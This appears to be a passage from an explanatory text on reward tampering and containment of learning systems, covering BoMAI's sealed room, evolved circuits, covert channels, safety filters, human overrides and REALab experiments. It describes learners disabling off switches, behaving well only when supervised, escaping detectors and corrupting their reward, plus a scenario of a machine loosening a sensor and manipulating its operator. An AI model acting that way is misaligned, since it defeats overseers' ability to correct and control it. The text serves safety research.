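*How BoMAI Might fail* also criticizes the physical design, though it grants that the design provides some safety against systems slightly more capable than humans. One objection, that an operator could claw through the concrete to reach the hardware, overlooks the near-vacuum between the glass box and the computer. An operator who broke the glass would let air into that space and set off the explosives. The post's objection to the pressure sensors that are supposed to detect this is stronger. The sensors have to connect to the system that ends the episode, and the computer might interfere with that connection. In one scenario, the learner varies the speed of its cooling fans so that their sound waves converge on a solder joint and gradually work it loose, disconnecting the sensor. The learner then encourages the operator to smash the glass.

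The fan scenario is speculation about a machine nobody has built, and it requires extraordinary precision, but it reveals a gap in the appendix. Cohen and colleagues analyse in detail which signals the operator could send through the walls, including neutrinos and gravitational waves, but give much less attention to the heat, sound and vibration that the computer produces inside the room, where the sensors and the stored rewards are.

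A reader of the post replied that a reinforcement learner would not pursue such a plan, because training strengthens habits that have brought reward before, and breaking out of the room never has, even if the learner can imagine it. The post's author answered that a simple rule, such as maximising the current in a particular wire of the reward circuit, would also have earned full reward throughout training and would favour breaking out. They did not settle the matter, but the reader's argument does not apply to BoMAI, which compares every possible plan, including untried ones, using its most probable world-model rather than acting on habit.

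## Circuits evolved on real hardware

The plan to shake a solder joint loose with cooling fans is imaginary, but searches run on real electronics have found and used physical effects that nobody designed. Two well-documented cases come from *evolvable hardware*, a field in which researchers use algorithms to design circuits. They typically use a *genetic algorithm*, which scores a population of candidate designs, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. The algorithm has no model of physics and does not plan. This isn't reinforcement learning, but the score acts as the reward because designs with higher scores leave more descendants.

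### A tone detector with unconnected parts

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry can be changed by software. The chip had a 64 × 64 grid of cells, each a small logic unit that exchanges signals with its four neighbours. The evolutionary algorithm controlled only a 10 × 10 corner, with one input and one output. A string of 1,800 bits determined each cell's logic function and where its signals went. No setting of the cells could damage the chip, so Thompson did not need to forbid any.

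The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or a timing component such as a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves, and many people thought the task was impossible.

To score a candidate, Thompson loaded it onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts of sound, five at each frequency, in random order. An integrator, which adds up voltage over time, measured the output during each burst. A desktop computer then calculated

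fitness = 1/10 · | k₁ · (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ · (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

so a circuit scored well if its average output differed between the two tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ correct a flaw in the measurement. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so without the correction, a circuit that merely connected its input to its output earned points. The constants differ by only about 0.7%, but Thompson found that without them the search became stuck on these useless circuits. The undeserved points were a small case of corruption, although no circuit had done anything to the integrator.

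The best of the 50 random circuits in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the best one made no visible errors. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output and discarded everything else, which left about half the cells and wires. A program then went through the cells in random order, held each at a constant value and scored the circuit again. If the score did not fall, the program kept that cell constant and tried another. Some cells had effects too small for this test to detect, so Thompson also watched the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He found 32 cells that could not be held constant without making the circuit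 worse.

Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Holding one in the top-left corner constant caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Another had a logic unit whose result went to none of its neighbours, yet holding that result constant severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected nearby ones through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

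Thompson had hoped for something like this, and had dropped the usual rules of circuit design so that the search could use any physical behavior of the silicon.

### A radio instead of an oscillator

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage alternates steadily. The circuit had to work without capacitors, using ten transistors on a board of programmable switches.

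Transistors rarely start oscillating by chance, so a score based only on oscillation could not guide the search. Layzell also gave points for the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. The rest of the score depended on how close the frequency was to 25 kHz and how steady it stayed over 20 samples taken in 2 milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly changing frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals happened to stay steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

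A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuits used the board's printed copper tracks as the aerial and an open switch, with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, as the input. A test confirmed the high impedance. When someone held a hand near one of the non-oscillating circuits, its output voltage often rose and stayed high until the person moved away or was earthed.

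Other circuits depended on equipment elsewhere in the laboratory. Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the power supply was extensively filtered. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and stopped working when it was unplugged. A simulated version worked once it included a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

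### What the search needed, and what it did not do

Neither the tone detector nor the radio altered its scoring rule or measuring equipment. The tone detector earned its score by distinguishing the tones, and the unconnected cells helped it do so. The radio gamed a rule that rewarded amplification and checked the frequency for only 2 milliseconds. The circuits that grounded themselves through the oscilloscope came closer to tampering because they made an instrument part of their own workings, but they used it to function rather than to produce a false reading.

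The experiments do support the third step of the argument against perfect isolation, that an output can have effects beyond the intended ones. Thompson's 1,800 bits could only choose logic functions and connections between neighbours. No bit was designed to disturb the power supply, but some settings apparently did that or something similar.

The search worked without any representation of a barrier. If a random change to the bits strengthened a stray coupling and raised the score, the search made more copies of the changed design. This works only if small improvements raise the score. Thompson's earlier attempts, which measured only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, failed.

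This qualifies the earlier argument that a trial-and-error learner would not try to break out of its room. The argument is reasonable for a plan that yields reward only when complete, such as bribing a technician. It is weaker for an influence that yields a little reward at first and more as it grows, because ordinary training can strengthen it one step at a time.

### Why the wiring diagram was not enough

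An engineer might check that a learner is isolated from its reward process by tracing the connections between them, and conclude that there is no influence if no path leads from one to the other. Thompson's analysis began the same way. Thompson cautiously assumed that every input to a cell could affect its output, even where the cell's logic ruled that out, but the method still discarded cells that mattered. Deleting an arrow from a causal influence diagram because the blueprint shows no wire would be the same mistake.

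Computer scientists have studied a closely related difficulty since the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program so that it cannot pass its user's data to anyone else. This is the *confinement problem*. Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* are places kept by the operating system where the program can write something that another program reads.
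- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- *Covert channels* are not meant to carry information at all. An example is the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs would not necessarily remove the channel.

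Lampson's channel categories were meant for information getting out, but they also apply to reward tampering, which requires influence getting in. In the sealed room, a persuasive answer reaches the operator through a legitimate channel, and the vibration of a cooling fan would reach the solder joint through a covert one.

Blocking every leak requires listing them all first. Lampson thought an operating system had a finite but surprisingly large number of channels, and doubted there was any rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

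But any such list comes from a model of the machine. Checking every route through the software leaves out the power supply, as with the noughts-and-crosses program. Adding the power supply makes the list longer, but it is complete only for the larger model. Thompson notes that designing the evolved circuit on paper would have required equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon, which is not practical.

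Engineers often lack a full description of the wiring. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on hardware reverse engineering, FPGA manufacturers typically do not disclose which configuration bits control which physical components. Thompson's chip was unusually well documented in this respect, but its documentation did not show what the unconnected cells would do.

Simulation partly solves this problem. Bird and Layzell argue that the radio could not have evolved in simulation, because whoever writes a simulation decides in advance which interactions are possible. They see this as a drawback, but it helps a designer who wants to contain a search. The simulator's software can still contain unintended routes, as when a sequence of button presses runs code in a video game.

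Conventional digital design gives similar protection. Engineers use clocks and restrict feedback loops so that each component settles at 0 or 1 before the next step, and small disturbances then usually make no difference. Thompson's circuit evolved without these constraints. A learner that sends text to an ordinary computer therefore has far less access to stray electrical effects than a search that configures the transistors directly. Neither experiment provides an estimate of D for such a learner.

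### Narrow channels and unreliable tricks

A designer may not need to close every channel. For users who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative: limiting how much information the covert channels can carry. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 response by Steven Lipner, who concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to degrade performance unreasonably. If so, the practical choice is to measure how much information covert channels can carry and limit it.

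Suppose tests show that a channel carries at most one bit per hour. It can then carry at most 24 bits in a day-long episode, far too few to transmit a new scoring program. But one bit is enough to switch between two scoring rules that are already installed. Lampson also points out that, given enough time, a suitable code can send information reliably through any nonzero effect, however small. And a limit like this applies only to channels that somebody has found and measured.

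Another reason for optimism is that a trick learned on one device may fail on the next. When Thompson moved the final population to a different part of the same chip, the score of the best circuit fell by about 7%. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved an oscillator on a newer FPGA and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. Even a simple oscillator they designed by hand ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz on four chips. A designer could use these differences by moving a trained system to new hardware, or by switching hardware during training so that relying on one chip's quirks rarely increases reward.

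This protection is weaker if the system keeps learning after the move. In Thompson's relocated population, another circuit was already within 0.1% of a perfect score, and the search recovered perfect performance in only 100 generations. Switching hardware also favours effects that all the chips share. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, hoping to evolve circuits that would work on any chip of that type.

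Searches of this kind have also become faster. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's task on a current chip and produced a working tone detector. Its setup can load more than 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier approaches, so if a hardware change removes a useful quirk, the search needs much less time to find another.

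## Game controllers, filters and other limits on what a learner may do

Most designers give a learner far less control than Thompson's search had, which configured a chip's cells directly. A game controller, one of the narrowest interfaces in common use, has only a handful of buttons, and each does something the game's programmers intended.

### Short menus and long sequences

A controller offers a *fixed menu*, the same list of actions at every step, so the learner never sends a command outside the list. The effects of those commands depend on the machine that receives them, and a designer who doesn't understand that machine can't guarantee what they will be.

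According to Everitt and colleagues, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets certain sequences of ordinary button presses run arbitrary code, which a capable learner could use to maximise its score directly. They call the example "partially real" because the bug exists but the learner that exploits it is hypothetical. Each press is permitted, so a rule that checks presses one at a time would not catch the sequence.

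Checking whole sequences of actions quickly becomes impossible. Ten permitted actions over 20 steps give 10^20 sequences, and testing a million per second would take about three million years.

But a large number of possible sequences doesn't by itself mean that any of them is harmful. Ten keys connected to a display that shows only the last key pressed also allow 10^20 sequences of 20 presses, yet these all end in one of ten states, which a tester can inspect in a minute. The risk depends on how many different states the sequences can reach and whether any of those states is harmful. A games console is harder to check than the display because its memory can keep traces of earlier presses. Even two kilobytes of memory have 2^16,384 possible contents, although a given program may never reach most of them.

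An action on a short menu can also stand for many smaller movements, as the can robot's "search for a can" does. Kumar and colleagues point out that the size of the actions affects how easily a learner stumbles on tampering while exploring. Suppose knocking the counter takes one particular sequence of 20 arm movements, each chosen from ten. A learner that picks movements at random has a one in 10^20 chance of producing that sequence on any attempt. Suppose instead that a separately trained arm controller makes the same 20 movements whenever it receives the instruction "tidy the shelf". If this is one of ten instructions on the learner's menu, a learner choosing at random knocks the counter one time in ten.

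### Masks and filters

A fixed menu allows the same actions in every state, but an action that is harmless in one state can be disastrous in another. A *mask* removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses, and can remove different ones in each state. If the learner gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mask removes the first, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

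A *filter* changes the learner's chosen action if it is unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. Replacement substitutes a random safe action or a fixed fail-safe one, while projection substitutes the safe action closest to the learner's choice.

Masks and filters both need a way to tell which actions are safe. For a hard guarantee, Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behavior of the real system. The model can be much simpler than the system, as long as it errs toward including too many possible behaviors. They conclude that provably safe methods do not apply without such a model.

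*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The learner decides when to open and close the valve, and tries to save energy.

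Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game against the environment, which may make any move the model allows. An action is safe if the learner can still avoid disaster afterwards, whatever the environment does. They call the resulting mask or filter a *shield*. In their water tank example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The valve can be open or closed in each second, so a single minute has about 10^18 possible histories. The shield covers them all because it checks the game's 602 states instead of sequences.

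The proof holds only for tanks that behave as the model describes. If the real tank does something the model rules out, the construction counts this as a win for the shield. Suppose a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second and no water flows out. A tank that contains 93 litres when the valve opens will overflow within three seconds, even though the proof is correct.

### When a proven filter is enough

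For some dangers, engineers know which states to avoid and can model how the system reaches them. A filter can then keep the system out of those states entirely, and it need not make the learner worse at its task.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner stays safe throughout training if its actions pass through a *perfect* filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the system to a state from which safety is no longer certain. Any algorithm that would converge without the filter still converges with it, and the best policy it can learn, run through the same filter, earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that training starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the rules of the environment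 do not change.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive in circles without hitting walls or pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe state. This check is valid because a stopped car is safe in these tasks. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task, and it did at least as well as cars trained without a filter. Another filter, which used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

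The same approach could keep the can robot's gripper out of the infrared beam. The engineers know where the beam is, how fast the arm moves and how long it takes to stop, so the problem is much like keeping a car away from a wall. Within that model, the filter reduces the chance of this kind of corruption to zero. But the robot could still nudge a shelf until a box fell through the beam, unless the model included the shelf. And nobody could write a comparable model of what the robot might say to the office manager, because nobody can list the states of mind in which the manager's corrections would be wrong.

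### A person who can override

When nobody can specify the dangerous states in advance, a person can watch the learner and block its actions. This protects only against dangers the person recognises in time, so the guarantee depends on the person's understanding of what is dangerous, which nobody has written down or checked.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this on three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked actions that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and took over. The researchers deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment.

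The network blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it only reduced deaths, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. The learner could gain from dying in this game, because a death at the right moment let it replay part of the first level and collect more points than it could earn on the second. An early version of the blocking network stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The network had presumably been trained on too few examples like this to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training labels, and the retrained network cut deaths by a factor of 20.

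Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed as examples. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Once the learner had mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, they came up only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the 120 examples to train the network meant to restrain the learner would take 110 days.

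### How learning algorithms respond to an override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked what a learner comes to do when something keeps changing its actions. They extend the Markov decision process to a *modified-action Markov decision process*, which adds a function

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without interference, this is simply π(a | s), the probability with which the learner chooses a. Masks, filters, human overrides and damaged motors all fit the definition. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who checks what the learner would do in one situation before letting it act in another.

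A learner can escape a modification by steering towards states where the modification is weaker, for instance by disabling an off switch, or by shaping its policy to avoid triggering the modification.

Langlois and Everitt analysed four algorithms. Three of them keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward after action a is carried out in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. They differ in how they value that next state:

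- *Q-learning* uses the highest Q available there, even if the supervisor would block that action.
- *Virtual Sarsa* uses the Q of an action drawn from the learner's own policy, again without regard to the supervisor.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the Q of the action that was in fact carried out next.
- *Evolution strategies* keep no such estimates. They try variations of the whole policy and favour those that collect more reward.

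Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world with no modification at all. For Q-learning, the reason is visible in the equation it solves,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over next actions a′. P_A does not appear anywhere. The proof requires that every action is carried out infinitely often in every state. A perfect mask violates this condition, because the forbidden action never runs and the algorithm gets no data about it. The result therefore concerns restrictions that sometimes let the action through.

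Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to later actions but ignores modifications to the current one. It can therefore favour disabling an off switch, but not disguising its policy. In some environments its equations have no solution, and Langlois and Everitt prove convergence only where one exists. Evolution strategies optimise the reward actually received, so they can favour both disabling the switch and disguising the policy.

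To test this, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment with a flawed reward. The learner first chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the learner acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the learner to abort, which lowers its reward by 3. The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs and the average reward that follows from these rules.

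| Policy | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wanted | Reality | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

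Evolution strategies learned a policy that behaves well when the supervisor is checking and exploits the flaw when the supervisor is not, but they needed far more training than the other algorithms. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa began close to the intended behaviour, then moved to a policy that the supervisor blocked almost every time. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper that models the same kind of process, notes that ignoring how the override works is generally suboptimal. Here, it earns 4.4 fewer points per episode than behaving as intended. Langlois and Everitt still consider these two algorithms arguably preferable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

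The Q-learning policy ignores the restriction and does nothing to weaken it, but its good behaviour depends entirely on the restriction staying in place. If someone switched off the supervisor, the policy would immediately start exploiting the flaw in reality and earn 2.8 on average.

Two grid worlds showed the same split. In one, a supervisor may stop the learner on its way to a goal unless the learner first disables an off switch. In the other, the learner can drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions are then random. Learners trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Testing an off switch on a Q-learner therefore reveals little about how a learner trained with evolution strategies would treat the same switch.

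The same algorithm can behave differently depending on whether its training data record the action it chose or the action that was carried out. In these experiments, Q-learning learned from the action that was carried out. Langlois and Everitt point out that if it had learned from the action it chose in the whisky world, it would have treated drunkenness as part of the environment and avoided the bottle. Designers of filters face the same choice. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the learner for the action it proposed or crediting that action with the reward for its safe replacement. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

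When Krasowski and colleagues compared such options on a simulated quadrotor, penalizing each intervention led to the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. A learner with a proven filter can avoid the penalty only by proposing actions verified as safe, but if the filter is imperfect, the learner can also avoid it by finding dangerous actions that the filter misses. The Road Runner learner was penalized whenever the network blocked it, but in the corner of the screen it could earn extra points without a penalty.

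That learner used a policy-gradient algorithm, which the convergence proofs do not cover. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* includes one test of a policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, in an appendix, alongside four other algorithms. Each learner chose among actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the modification favoured actions to which the learner had given low probability. Evolution strategies learned to ask for the worst action most often and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best action and the middle one, and averaged −0.54. The other three algorithms kept asking for the best action and averaged −0.46. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

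## A simulated world in which reward is stored in movable blocks

None of the learners in those experiments could tamper with the reward signal that trained them. The Road Runner learner found a way to collect extra points, but the score reached its training algorithm through code that no joystick movement could alter. Ordinary simulators don't let a learner change its own reward signal, so Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated world in which researchers can observe tampering.

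In REALab, the learner controls a character in a 3D world of rooms, gates and apples, which it sees from the character's point of view. A program stores the reward in the world as the distance between two blocks, and the training algorithm reads it from there rather than through a separate channel. The learner can push, carry or throw the blocks.

### How two blocks hold a number

One block is the base and the other is the offset. The program writes a number by placing the offset block that far from the base block's original position. The training algorithm reads the number by measuring the current distance between the blocks.

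Suppose the base block starts at position 2. A reward of 1 puts the offset block at 3, and the reading is 3 − 2 = 1. If the learner moves the offset block to 8, the reading becomes 6, but only until the program writes the next reward and puts the block back. If the learner instead moves the base block to −8, the program still puts the offset block at 3, and the reading is 3 − (−8) = 11. Every later reward is also 10 too high, because the program keeps placing the offset block relative to the base block's old position. Kumar and colleagues wanted both the temporary effect, which resembles a person giving one wrong rating, and the lasting one, which resembles a person whose preferences have changed.

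The apple count also reaches the reward program through a movable object, so the learner can corrupt the program's input as well as its output. The learner cannot rewrite its own code, though, so it is only partly embedded.

### True feedback, queries and corruption

REALab has a mathematical counterpart, the *corrupt feedback Markov decision process*. It adds two things to the textbook model. The learner can ask about something other than what it has just done, and the answer can change on its way back. Each step runs as follows:

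1. In state S_t, the learner takes an action A_t and also submits a query K_t.
2. The feedback process works out the true feedback, D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t).
3. The world moves to its next state, S_{t+1}, which depends on the action.
4. The learner observes D̃_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}), where c is the *corruption function*.

If c always returns the true feedback unchanged, the secure feedback assumption holds. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is the action taken and the true feedback is its reward. Tampering occurs when the action changes the state of the world, S_{t+1}, for instance by moving a block, and that state changes the feedback returned.

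The task's true reward is separate in the model, and researchers use it only to evaluate the learner afterwards. They can therefore compare how well a learner did with how well it appeared to do. In REALab, nobody has to write down the corruption function because the simulated physics of the blocks determines it.

### What learners did in the Unlock Door task

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues used REALab to compare learning methods on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room. Standing on a sensor unlocks the door to a second room, which holds a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

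Most learners trained for eight hours, or about 100 million steps. The standard learner, which tries to maximise the total reward it reads from the blocks, trained for 24 hours. The researchers then froze each learner and averaged its results over 5,000 episodes and, in most cases, two separate training runs. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point, so a learner that added 9 to every reading would not count.

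Other learners trained on approval, a rating that already accounts for an action's long-run consequences, and each action was judged only by its own rating. In *decoupled* approval, the supervisor rates a different action from the one the learner takes. The learners were compared with one that had secure reward, meaning it received the true reward directly instead of through the blocks.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
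|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Secure reward with a tampering detector | 2% | 14.4 |

The standard learner went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Its observed returns were roughly 300 times larger than those of the learner with secure reward, while its true return was about 1. Capping each reading at 10, the largest legitimate reward, would probably not have prevented this. A learner that moved the base block far enough would still have read 10 on every step, so in two steps it would have observed more reward than the 14.8 points the learner with secure reward earned in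 a whole episode.

The learner with secure reward gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably came from knocking into them on its way to the apples. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a mere failure to leave the feedback mechanism alone, so they recommend comparing each learner with a baseline. In this room, 6% is roughly how often a competent apple collector disturbs the blocks by accident. That rate can be lowered, since a learner with secure reward and a penalty for disturbing the blocks brought it down to 2%.

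### The detector that the learner got around

Penalising tampering seems simpler than changing the learning method. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, using labelled examples from standard learners and from learners with secure reward. They subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if this probability exceeded 0.5. Ending the episode stopped the learner from using tampering to escape the penalty.

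In tests on a standard learner it had not seen before, the detector caught every episode that contained tampering. It never cut short an episode of the learner with secure reward, and the drop in that learner's tampering from 6% to 2% came from the detector's penalty.

When a standard learner trained against the detector, it eventually found a way to tamper undetected, though this took longer than learning to tamper without a detector. By the end, the learner tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. The increase from 78% to 84% means little, because the standard learners' rates varied by 20 percentage points between training runs. The detector clearly did not solve the problem, and the true return stayed close to 1.

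The tests measured how well the detector recognised the kinds of tampering earlier learners had used. Training against the detector rewarded the new learner for finding other kinds, much as training had led the Road Runner learner to the corner of the screen. Uesato and colleagues suggest keeping a detector out of training and using it to decide whether to deploy the finished system. They also see detectors as a useful addition to methods that remove the incentive, because a penalty can discourage the tampering they recognise.

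### What approval changed

Learners trained on approval tampered far less than the standard learner, even without decoupling. They gathered apples as intended until their route took them next to a block, and then picked it up. A learner that optimizes only its next rating gains nothing by crossing the room to reach a block, but it will use one within reach.

The short horizon may not explain all of the drop from 78% to 18%, because the approval learners also had a much better teacher. Their ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task with secure reward. It rated each action by its estimated total future reward minus the average over all actions. In effect, the approval learners copied an expert's preferences, while the standard learner had to discover the task from the reward for individual apples.

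The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate, because the approval learners with and without it had the same teacher and the same horizon. With policy gradients, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as with secure reward. Rates for the approval learners varied by less than 3 percentage points between training runs, so the drop is probably real, though two runs is a very small sample. The true returns, 13.4 and 13.7, are too close to distinguish.

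In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the learner had to collect some objects and avoid others. This time the researchers trained the approving network to give low ratings to tampering. The standard learner tampered in 68% of episodes. The policy-gradient learners tampered in 1%, with or without decoupling, and so did the learner with secure reward.

### Rating one action while taking another

The idea of training on approval goes back to Paul Christiano, who proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent picks the action it expects a human overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, instead of the action it expects to have the best outcome. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a version that carries out 99% of its actions without asking anyone. In the remaining 1%, a second learner can challenge the proposed action, and a human operator then scores both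 the proposal and the challenge. The learners always choose as if the operator will score their choices.

Uesato and colleagues explain their method by starting from a slower one, in which the learner describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a rating before carrying it out. An action that would corrupt the ratings cannot corrupt its own, because the supervisor has already given it. But a person would have to rate every action in real time.

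Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. In each state s, the learner draws two actions independently from its current policy π. It carries out the first, a, and asks for a rating of the second, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to the rating. If a disturbs the blocks, the disturbance affects the rating of k, but because k was drawn independently, it is no more likely than usual to be the action that caused the disturbance.

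The proof that this works on average takes a few lines. Assume that corruption adds an amount c(s′) to the rating, where s′ is the next state, and that this amount is the same whichever action the supervisor is rating. The learner then observes δ(s, k) + c(s′). Write g(k) for ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · g(k)]

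= E[δ(s, k) · g(k)] + E[c(s′) · g(k)]

= E[δ(s, k) · g(k)] + E[c(s′)] · E[g(k)]

= E[δ(s, k) · g(k)].

The second step splits the sum. The third is valid because s′ depends on a, which the learner drew independently of k. The last holds because g(k) averages to zero over the learner's own policy. For the same reason, a system can't learn when its reward doesn't depend on its outputs. Here this helps the designers, because the corruption is the part that doesn't depend on the action being rated.

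Decoupling removes the incentive to tamper, because training no longer favours the actions that move the blocks. The learner can still move them, so the opportunity to tamper is unchanged.

### A two-action example

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem that has only two actions, here called *work* and *push*. The supervisor's true rating is 1 for work and 0 for push, but pushing adds 10 to the rating returned on that step.

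Suppose the learner chooses each action half the time, and a single parameter controls its preference for work. For this parameter, g is +0.5 when the rated action is work and −0.5 when it is push. Without decoupling, the rated action is the one the learner takes. Working gives an update of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and pushing gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is −2.25, so the learner shifts towards pushing.

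With decoupling, there are four equally likely cases:

| Action taken | Action rated | Observed rating | Update towards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | +0.5 |
| Work | Push | 0 | 0 |
| Push | Work | 11 | +5.5 |
| Push | Push | 10 | −5 |

The average is (0.5 + 0 + 5.5 − 5) / 4 = 0.25. Without corruption, the average would be half of 0.5, which is also 0.25.

The corruption cancels only on average, so individual updates range from −5 to +5.5, while the trend the learner needs to follow is 0.25 per step. The trend takes about 220 steps to outweigh the random variation. If pushing added 1,000 instead of 10, it would take about 2 million steps. The size of the corruption no longer determines which action the learner comes to prefer, but it affects how long the learner takes to form that preference.

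Uesato and colleagues ran this problem 100 times from random starting points, and the decoupled policy-gradient learner settled on the right action in 95 runs. In the other five, it started with such a strong preference for pushing that it rarely tried anything else. The version without decoupling never settled on the right action. The researchers also generated 1,000 larger random problems, each with 10 states and four actions, and counted a learner as successful if it earned at least 80% of its teacher's true return. The decoupled learner succeeded in all of them and the ordinary approval learner in 35%.

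Independent draws are not enough for every algorithm. While a Q-learner prefers pushing, it mostly pushes and mostly asks about pushing, so most of the inflated ratings go into its estimate of the value of pushing. If it switches to work, it mostly asks about work, when ratings are no longer inflated. The estimate for work then falls, while the estimate for pushing stays high because the learner rarely updates it, so the learner soon prefers pushing again.

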